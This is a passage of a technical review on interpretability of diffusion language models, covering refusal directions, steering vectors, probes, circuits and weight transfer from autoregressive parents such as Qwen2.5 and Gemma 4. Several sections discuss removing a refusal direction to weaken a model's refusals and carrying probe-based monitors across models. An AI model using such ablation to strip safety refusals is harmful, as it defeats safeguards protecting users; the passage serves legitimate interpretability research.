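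The direction is therefore not tied to English wording. It could still represent a request's topic or its harmfulness, because translation preserves both. Using the logit lens, the researchers found that LLaDA's intermediate layers decoded mostly to Chinese tokens for inputs in both languages, before returning to the input's language near the end. This is consistent with shared representations, but it is not specific evidence about refusal.

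### The null result in Llama-3

When Shnaidman and colleagues applied LLaDA's direction to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an autoregressive model, neither score changed measurably. They conclude that the direction is specific to masked diffusion models and that steerable representations depend on the architecture. The experiment can't support this, because two models trained separately need not use the same axes.

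If you apply a rotation R to every vector in a model's residual stream and adjust the weights to match, the model writes the same text, but its refusal direction changes from d to R·d. Removing d from the rotated model would do almost nothing, even though both models represent refusal in the same way.

Vectors in both models have 4,096 numbers. The cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions is typically about

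1 / √4096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

and removing a random direction takes away, on average, 1/4096 of a vector's squared length. If LLaDA's direction is effectively random for Llama-3, the expected result is no change. Llama-3-8B does have a refusal direction of its own, as it was among the models that Arditi and colleagues studied.

The same problem arises between two autoregressive models. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) rotates the refusal direction from one pretraining run before testing it on another, even though the runs share a training method. Researchers could fit such a rotation between LLaDA and Llama-3 on ordinary text and repeat the test, which would make a null result more informative. A diffusion model and the autoregressive model it was initialized from would be a better pair, since they may still share many of their axes.

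### Adding the direction, and general ability

The revised paper doesn't test whether adding the direction makes LLaDA refuse harmless requests, and it gives no scores on general benchmarks after removing it. The evidence for LLaDA thus covers only half of what Arditi and colleagues showed for autoregressive models. They also chose their direction partly because it left other behaviour intact.

Lee and colleagues ran the closest test of adding a direction, on LLaDA-8B, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream-7B. They paired each request with a refusal and with a harmful answer, masked the same positions in both, and took the difference at the masked positions. They repeated this with 30%, 50%, 70% and 80% of the tokens masked and averaged the results. Because the request and the share of masked tokens are the same on both sides, neither harmful requests nor denoising progress can account for the difference,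 though tone and wording still could.

A second direction, the difference between harmful and harmless requests, controls the strength of the push:

g = clip((s − τ) / δ, 0, 1)

Here s measures how far the current state extends along that second direction, τ is a threshold, δ sets how gradually the push increases, and clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. With τ = 7 and an illustrative δ of 2, s = 8 gives half strength and s = 6 gives none.

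The full method barely increased refusals of harmless requests in the two LLaDA models. In Dream, it lowered them from 33% to 24% on XSTest, which includes safe requests that resemble harmful ones. Scores on MATH-500 and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed, but LLaDA-8B lost some accuracy on GSM8K.

These results can't show whether adding the direction causes refusal, since the formula is meant to switch off steering for harmless requests. The method also re-masks part of the prompt when a classifier detects an unsafe response, so the side effects can't be attributed to steering alone. A direct test would add the direction at constant strength to harmless requests and count the refusals.

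The paper describes calculating the steering strength before the steered layer, so that both steps fit into one pass. For Dream, however, it lists layer 17 for the calculation and layer 14 for the steering, so it is unclear how both would fit into one pass.

No published work appears to have repeated the removal experiment in Dream or DiffusionGemma. *An Optimal Transport View of Activation Steering In Masked Diffusion Models* includes Dream, but for instruction following rather than refusal. The evidence so far that refusal depends on one direction comes from the two closely related LLaDA models, with weaker support from MMaDA.

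## What survives when an autoregressive model is converted into a diffusion model

LLaDA's refusal direction had no effect in Llama-3, but those two models never shared weights. Dream began as a copy of Qwen2.5 and DiffusionGemma as a copy of Gemma 4, so their activations may still encode information along many of the same directions as the original models. If so, researchers can reuse the probes, feature dictionaries and steering vectors they have already built for the originals.

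Several things may survive the conversion, and none of them guarantees the others. The converted model may have a similar geometry, meaning its vectors change from layer to layer much as the original's did. It may compute its answers through the same circuits, the connections between attention heads and feed-forward layers that matter for a task. A probe trained on the original may still work on the converted model's vectors, and a steering vector from the original may still change the converted model's text.

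### How developers convert a model

Converting a trained autoregressive model into a diffusion model takes much less compute than training a diffusion model from scratch. DiffuLLaMA was an early example, from a project that converted GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 127 million to 7 billion parameters. Ye and colleagues built Dream the same way.

| | DiffuLLaMA | Dream | DiffusionGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
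| Starting model | LLaMA-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma 4 26B A4B, after instruction tuning |
| Noise in the input | mask symbols | mask symbols | random tokens |
| Attention | both directions | both directions | both directions within a canvas, causal elsewhere |
| Tokens to predict | masked ones | masked ones | all tokens in the canvas |

Removing the causal mask changes the vectors even before any further training, because the same weights now also mix information from later tokens, including mask tokens, into each vector.

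The training objective changes too. The standard masked diffusion loss gives all masked tokens in a text the same weight, 1/t. Dream instead gives each masked position n a weight that depends on how much visible text is nearby:

w(n) = ½ · Σ p · (1 − p)^(|n − i| − 1)

The sum runs over the visible positions i, and p controls how quickly their contribution falls with distance. If p is 0.5, for example, a masked token with visible words directly on both sides has a weight of at least 0.5, while one whose only visible word is four positions away has a weight of about 0.03. Training therefore gives more weight to masked tokens that nearby words help to predict.

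Dream keeps Qwen2.5's layer structure and still predicts each token from the vector one position to its left. Keeping this shift helps the old features survive, because training would otherwise have to move what each vector stores about the next token one position to the right. *Dream-Coder 7B* (2025), a code model built from Qwen2.5-Coder, keeps the shift for the same reason.

Dream's further training used 580 billion tokens, about 3% of the 18 trillion used to train Qwen2.5. These tokens came from open collections of text, mathematics and code, not from Qwen2.5's training data. Any difference between the two models may therefore reflect the new data as well as the new objective.

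DiffusionGemma's conversion used less than 10% of Gemma 4's total training budget. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the model could not denoise text before the conversion. It soon learned to give good direct answers, but took much longer to learn to produce coherent chains of thought. The conversion also added the small self-conditioning network, which has no counterpart in Gemma 4.

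DiffusionGemma can still write autoregressively if its weights go back into Gemma 4's architecture. The table compares scores with chain of thought, in percent.

| Test | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | DiffusionGemma, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
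| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 82.6 | 78.8 | 77.6 |

On AIME, DiffusionGemma loses 4.1 points when it writes one token at a time and 19.2 when it denoises, so most of the loss comes from the way it generates text. One likely reason it retains what it does of Gemma 4's ability is that it still reads the prompt and finished canvases with causal attention, so its training never stopped using that mode. Dream's training had no causal part, so Dream may not have kept as much of Qwen2.5's ability.

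### Similar geometry

*Skip to the Good Part* (Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2026) compared how much each layer changes a token's vector in Dream, Qwen2.5 and LLaDA. The measure was the cosine similarity between the vector before and after the layer, which is 1 if the direction stays the same and 0 if the two vectors are at right angles. Dream's similarities closely followed Qwen2.5's across the layers. LLaDA's differed, starting above 0.95 in the early layers and falling later.

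Dream also resembled Qwen2.5 more than LLaDA in how much the vectors of neighbouring tokens differed within a layer. In LLaDA's early layers, neighbouring tokens had similar vectors, and larger differences appeared mainly in late layers. In Dream and Qwen2.5, the vectors changed substantially from one token to the next at every depth.

These comparisons don't test whether Dream and Qwen2.5 represent any features along the same directions, because each similarity is between two vectors from the same model. Applying the same rotation to all of Dream's vectors would leave its profile unchanged, but probes trained on Qwen2.5 would no longer work on them. Two models with unrelated features could also have similar profiles if their layers happened to change the vectors by similar amounts.

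Goel and colleagues also tested the models with some layers skipped. They chose layers that barely changed the vectors and never skipped two in a row. The table shows each model's score as a percentage of its score with all layers.

| Test | Layers skipped | LLaDA-Instruct | Dream base | Dream-Instruct | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2 | 101.3 | 76.8 | 84.6 | 34.9 |
| HumanEval | 2 | 100.0 | 66.2 | 70.3 | 64.7 |
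| MBPP | 2 | 123.1 | 60.5 | 70.3 | 75.3 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 102.5 | 44.5 | 25.0 | 20.6 |
| HumanEval | 4 | 92.2 | 43.1 | 26.6 | 41.2 |
| MBPP | 4 | 115.4 | 53.5 | 37.8 | 35.8 |

LLaDA kept at least 88% of its score on every test with six of its 32 layers skipped. Dream and Qwen2.5, which have 28 layers, lost much more with only two skipped. In this respect Dream is clearly more like its parent, Qwen2.5, than like LLaDA.

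The comparison between Dream and Qwen2.5 is less clear. On GSM8K, Dream seems much more robust to skipped layers, but Qwen2.5 solved only 49% of the problems with all its layers, compared with 77% for Dream's base model. Ye and colleagues found the two models competitive in mathematics, so the prompt or the answer-extraction method probably suited Qwen2.5 badly. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5 retained nearly as much of its score as Dream's base model with two or four layers skipped. On MBPP, it retained more with two skipped but much less with four.

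Skipping adjacent layers did far more damage than skipping non-adjacent ones. When two adjacent layers could be skipped, Dream retained 14.1% of its GSM8K score, compared with 76.8% when they could not. With six layers skipped, LLaDA's retention fell from 91.8% to 75.3% when adjacent skips were allowed. This helps reconcile LLaDA's robustness with Zhong and colleagues' finding that removing its first four blocks together reduced its accuracy to zero.

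### A single channel in LLaDA

LLaDA's early layers look so similar partly because a single coordinate of its vectors is very large. Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026), in *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, found that this coordinate, channel 3848, dominates the first half of the network at every token position, with a value up to five times that of the next largest outlier.

A coordinate like this can hide differences in the others. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 100/101, or about 0.99, but without the first coordinate their similarity is 0. When Conzelmann and colleagues left out channel 3848, the similarity between LLaDA's layers fell but remained higher than the similarity between Llama-3.1-8B's layers, so the channel accounts for only part of the redundancy.

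LLaDA needs this channel even though it barely varies between tokens. Removing it lowered the model's accuracy on a small set of GSM8K problems from 83% to zero, and in one example the model only repeated the word "buy." Removing the largest channel from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by four points. An intervention that happens to disturb a necessary direction could therefore ruin the text for reasons unrelated to the concept under study.

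Dream has no such pattern. Conzelmann and colleagues found that its layer similarities are almost identical to Qwen2.5's, which agrees with the results of Goel and colleagues. The finding has the same limitation, though, because the similarities are again measured within each model.

LLaDA and Dream also differ in training data, tokenizer, number of layers and hidden size. Dream shares its architecture with Qwen2.5, so some of their resemblance might have appeared even if Dream had started from random weights. The evidence is consistent with inheritance, but it doesn't show how much the initial weights contributed.

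To test the effect of the training objective, Conzelmann and colleagues trained two models with 160 million parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, one autoregressively and the other with masked diffusion. The average similarity among the first four layers was 0.877 in the diffusion model and 0.818 in the autoregressive one. Among the last four, it was 0.787 and 0.829, respectively. The diffusion objective seems to make early layers more alike, although neither model had a channel like LLaDA's. Converting this autoregressive model to diffusion and comparing the result with both originals would directly test what the converted model inherits, while keeping the architecture and data the same.

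### The same circuits

Two models can have similar layer profiles and still solve a task through different connections. In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) compared Qwen2.5's circuits with Dream's, and LLaMA-2's with DiffuLLaMA's. An edge in these circuits is a connection through which one attention head or feed-forward layer affects another. They used gradients to estimate how much each edge contributes to the output, then kept the 1,000 highest-scoring edges in each model.

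One of their tasks was indirect object identification. In "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". The other was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. To compare two sets of edges, they divided the number of shared edges by the number that appear in either set. If two sets of 1,000 share s edges, the overlap is

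J = s / (2,000 − s), so s = 2,000 · J / (1 + J)

For J = 0.193 this gives 386 / 1.193, or about 324 shared edges. Kong and colleagues also compared the 100 most important components (attention heads and feed-forward layers). Those scores convert to whole numbers of shared components in the same way, with 200 in place of 2,000.

| Models and task | Edge overlap | Shared edges out of 1,000 | Component overlap | Shared components out of 100 |
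|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 and Dream, indirect object | 0.193 | 324 | 0.105 | 19 |
| LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA, indirect object | 0.088 | 162 | 0.124 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5 and Dream, Countdown | 0.008 | 16 | 0.093 | 17 |
| LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA, Countdown | 0.032 | 62 | 0.081 | 15 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the converted models "largely preserve" the old circuitry for indirect object identification and reorganise it for Countdown. The edge counts support a difference between the tasks, but "largely" is hard to justify when about two thirds of Dream's top edges and five sixths of DiffuLLaMA's are new. The component overlap between Qwen2.5 and Dream is nearly the same on both tasks, at 19 and 17 out of 100.

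It is also unclear how much overlap to expect by chance. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, each with 28 attention heads and a feed-forward layer, or 812 components in total. Two random sets of 100 components would share about 12, so the observed overlaps of 17 and 19 are only slightly higher. There are close to a million possible edges, so two random sets of 1,000 would share about one. Even the 16 shared edges on Countdown are well above that.

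Random sets are still a poor baseline, because some edges probably matter for almost any task. A better one, which the main text doesn't give, would be the overlap between circuits found in the same model with two different samples of prompts. If Qwen2.5's own circuits shared only 400 edges across samples, the 324 shared with Dream would indicate that Dream had kept most of what the method can detect, but if they shared 900, 324 would indicate a large change. The main text also lacks a comparison with a version of Qwen2.5 trained further on Dream's data without a change of objective, which would be another useful baseline.

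The researchers also ran the diffusion models for a single denoising step on indirect object identification, but on Countdown they used as many steps as the answer had tokens and averaged the circuits over those steps. Averaging over many different partial texts could make a circuit less similar to Qwen2.5's even if conversion had not changed the model's method. Ye and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5 solves only 6.2% of Countdown problems and Dream 16.0%, so the Qwen2.5 circuit for Countdown comes from a model that mostly fails at the task.

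The location of the change is more informative than the overlap scores. On Countdown, both converted models used more early-layer connections than their parents, which relied more on middle and late layers. This shift is plausible for models that can gather information from the whole text at once. It also suggests that later layers in a converted model could process a steering vector from an autoregressive model differently, even if the vector's direction still has the same meaning.

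### Probes from Gemma 4 in DiffusionGemma

The August 2026 study that measured DiffusionGemma's commitment times also tested directly whether tools from Gemma 4 still work on DiffusionGemma. It compared the vectors the two models produced for the same texts, using cosine similarity and centered kernel alignment. Centered kernel alignment measures whether texts with similar vectors in one model also have similar vectors in the other, so rotating all of one model's vectors doesn't affect it.

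The similarity between the models fell substantially with depth. The researchers ran DiffusionGemma with both causal and bidirectional attention to separate the effect of further training from that of the change in attention. Some of the drop occurred even with causal attention, so it came from the further training. Switching to bidirectional attention lowered the similarity even more.

Even so, most of what the probes detected carried over. The researchers trained linear probes on Gemma 4 for 56 concepts, such as whether a headline is clickbait, using up to 1,024 training texts for most concepts. They applied the same probes to DiffusionGemma's vectors for 256 held-out texts per concept. On average, the AUC remained close to its value in Gemma 4. For one pair of clickbait examples, the probe's scores were nearly identical in the two models.

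A probe can keep working while similarity falls because it uses only one direction. If conversion changes a vector from h to h′, the probe's score changes by

w · h′ − w · h = w · (h′ − h)

Conversion doesn't change a probe's score if it moves the vector at right angles to the probe's weight vector, w. For example, if w is (1, 0, 0) and conversion changes a vector from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 2), the cosine similarity between the two vectors is only 0.75, but the probe's score is 2 in both cases. DiffusionGemma's vectors have about 2,800 dimensions, and 56 probes can depend on at most 56 of them, or 2%, so the other 98% could change completely without affecting any probe's score.

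AUC also doesn't reflect some changes that would matter in use. It depends only on how the probe ranks the texts, so it stays the same if conversion lowers every score by 3, even though a monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed score would then miss many cases. Someone who moves a probe from Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma should therefore reset the threshold using examples from DiffusionGemma.

Probes trained on DiffusionGemma itself with bidirectional attention scored slightly higher than the others. The researchers suggest that bidirectional attention may organise the information better, but note that DiffusionGemma has also had more training. They read all vectors at the last token, which can draw on the whole text with either type of attention, so any benefit from bidirectional attention must come through the earlier tokens, whose vectors can then draw on the words after them.

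The main limitation is that the concept datasets consist of finished texts. In the early denoising steps, most of the canvas is random tokens, and a probe might do much worse there. The result is good evidence that concept directions survive the conversion, but it doesn't show how early in a run the old probes become reliable.

### Steering vectors and the Jacobian lens

The same researchers tested steering on 11 concepts, including happiness. For each one, they took the difference in mean activations at the last token between texts with the property and texts with the opposite property. They added the resulting direction at layers 9 to 19 while the model continued a neutral prompt, and subtracted it in a second run. A judge saw the two continuations in random order and had to pick the one produced by adding the direction.

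Directions from Gemma 4 largely kept their effect in DiffusionGemma, according to the judge's choices. This is stronger evidence of survival than the probe results, because a direction has to influence later computation as well as carry information. But the test is lenient, because the judge compares two texts steered in opposite directions and can choose correctly even when the effect is small. The judge's accuracy also doesn't measure how fluent the text was.

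In one setup, the researchers added the direction to the last 80% of the prompt's positions. DiffusionGemma reads its prompt with causal attention, much as Gemma 4 does, so a vector added there may work without acting on the denoising states. LLaDA's refusal direction likewise had most of its effect at prompt positions. Adding the Gemma 4 vectors only to the canvas, at early and late steps separately, would be a stricter test.

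The third tool was the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Like the logit lens, it translates an internal vector into tokens, but it first corrects for what the later layers usually do to that vector:

p = softmax(U · norm(J · h))

J is the average Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each coordinate of the last layer changes when a coordinate at the chosen layer changes slightly. The researchers estimated it on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. If a small push along some direction at layer 10 usually ends up as a push towards "river" at the output, the J-lens would decode that direction as "river." The logit lens would miss this connection if the direction looked nothing like the output direction for "river."

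One lens was fitted to Gemma 4 and two to DiffusionGemma, one for each attention mode, and each lens was applied to both models. Each task had an intermediate word that the model should need to reach its answer. The score was the share of layers and positions at which this word was among the lens's top 20 tokens. Lenses fitted to one model largely worked on the other. In a rhyming task, both models' vectors pointed to the rhyme word a line before it was due.

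The lenses would agree to some extent for any models with similar output layers, even if their other computations had diverged. Layers only add to the residual stream, so J always contains a direct path from the chosen layer to the output, and these models would share that path. The logit lens uses only the direct path, so its score would be a good baseline for measuring how much the transferred J adds.

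The J-lens also showed that, on some problems, a position before a number already pointed to that number. This can happen in DiffusionGemma, but not in Gemma 4, because information from later tokens can flow backwards. An old lens may therefore still identify the right word in DiffusionGemma, but at an unexpected position, which is a problem for any method that reads the model at one fixed position.

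### From Qwen2.5 to Dream

For Dream, the closest evidence comes from moving changes in weights rather than directions between vectors. Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, subtracted the weights of Qwen2.5-7B from those of its instruction-tuned version. They then added the difference to Dream's base model:

new Dream = Dream base + α · (Qwen2.5-Instruct − Qwen2.5 base)

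Without further training, this raised Dream's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 percentage points. The value of α was chosen using one benchmark per model, and the average gain on the remaining benchmarks across Dream and two code models was 4.8 points. Mixing the Qwen2.5 update with each diffusion model's own instruction tuning improved all nine benchmark results.

This is good evidence that Dream still uses much of Qwen2.5's coordinate system. A change to a layer's weights helps only if the layer receives its inputs along roughly the same directions as before and later layers use its outputs in the same way. If conversion had rotated Dream's vectors, the Qwen2.5 update would have acted on the wrong directions and probably damaged the model. Some of the gain may come from simple behaviors that base models often lack, such as stating the final answer in the expected format.

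Qin and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 and Dream separately on the same 100,000 mathematics problems. The two weight updates had a cosine similarity of 0.009, and those of a matching pair of code models had a similarity of 0.016. They describe the updates as nearly orthogonal, but two random directions among 7 billion weights would typically have a similarity of about 0.00001. Chance could produce a higher value for real updates, because they are not spread evenly over the weights. Still, the two updates may have slightly more in common than "orthogonal" suggests.

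The effects of the updates were far better aligned than their weights. The researchers saved partly masked texts from Dream's own denoising runs, added each update to Dream in turn, and measured how the final-layer vectors changed. The two sets of changes were also better aligned than the changes from a random update of the same size. Because the researchers measured only the final layer, this alignment may mainly reflect that both updates favour the same tokens. Repeating the measurement in the middle layers would show whether they also change the same internal features.

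Conzelmann and colleagues write that Dream's weights stay close to Qwen2.5's, while Qin and colleagues write that a converted model's weights can differ substantially from its parent's. Both can be true, since a change can be small relative to the original weights but large compared with a typical round of instruction tuning. Reporting how much the weights change at each layer, both in the conversion and in Qwen2.5's instruction tuning, would make the two statements comparable.

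### A controlled test of inherited features

No published test appears to have used sparse features from Qwen2.5 to read or steer Dream. Chiu and Liu used a Qwen2.5 probe to predict whether Dream would answer correctly, but they applied it to Qwen2.5's own vectors. Most of what a direct test needs already exists, because *DLM-Scope* trained sparse autoencoders on both models at the same six layers. Autoencoders trained on Dream's base model already work on its instruction-tuned version up to layer 23, and the next experiment could try the same swap between Qwen2.5 and Dream.

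To isolate the effect of conversion, the experiment needs a third model, Qwen2.5 trained on Dream's 580 billion tokens with the ordinary next-token objective. If probes lose as much accuracy in this model as in Dream, the loss comes from the new data or the extra training rather than from diffusion. Training on that many tokens is expensive, so a smaller model or a shorter run might be necessary.

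Researchers should test probes on Dream in stages, moving from familiar inputs to unfamiliar ones. Dream would first process finished texts with a causal mask, then the same texts with bidirectional attention, and finally versions with some tokens masked. For the masked texts, researchers should score visible and masked positions separately and account for the one-place shift. The stage at which a probe fails would show whether training, attention or masking caused the failure.

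A transferred probe also needs a fair upper limit, because a concept may be harder to read in Dream whatever the method. One option is to compare it with a probe trained on Dream itself:

share retained = (AUC of the Qwen2.5 probe − 0.5) / (AUC of the Dream probe − 0.5)

If the Qwen2.5 probe has an AUC of 0.82 in Dream and Dream's own probe has 0.90, the share retained above the chance level of 0.5 is 0.32 / 0.40, or 80%. If the share is 95% for the model with ordinary further training, the change to diffusion accounts for 15 of the 20 points lost. Steering vectors can be compared by how much of the concept each adds at the same loss of fluency.

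If a probe fails, the feature may still exist along another direction. Researchers could fit a rotation between the models on ordinary text and try the probe again. They could also train a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the vectors of two models from one list of features. A feature is shared if it has a strong direction in both models, and specific to one model if it has a direction only there. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trains a crosscoder on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of vectors from matching tokens. Matching tokens would be easier for Qwen2.5 and Dream, except at masked positions, where Qwen2.5 has no equivalent input.

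Testing whether refusal directions survive conversion would need a different pair of models. Dream was converted from the base version of Qwen2.5 and then instruction-tuned on 1.8 million examples from other sources, so Qwen2.5-Instruct and Dream-Instruct learned most of their refusal behaviour separately. If the refusal direction from one had no effect in the other, this wouldn't show that conversion had destroyed it. DiffusionGemma is a better candidate because Gemma 4 had already been instruction-tuned before the conversion. Another option is the version of Dream that Qin and colleagues made by adding Qwen2.5's instruction-tuning update. If that model refuses harmful requests, removing Qwen2.5's refusal direction from it would test whether the direction still controls refusal in a diffusion model.
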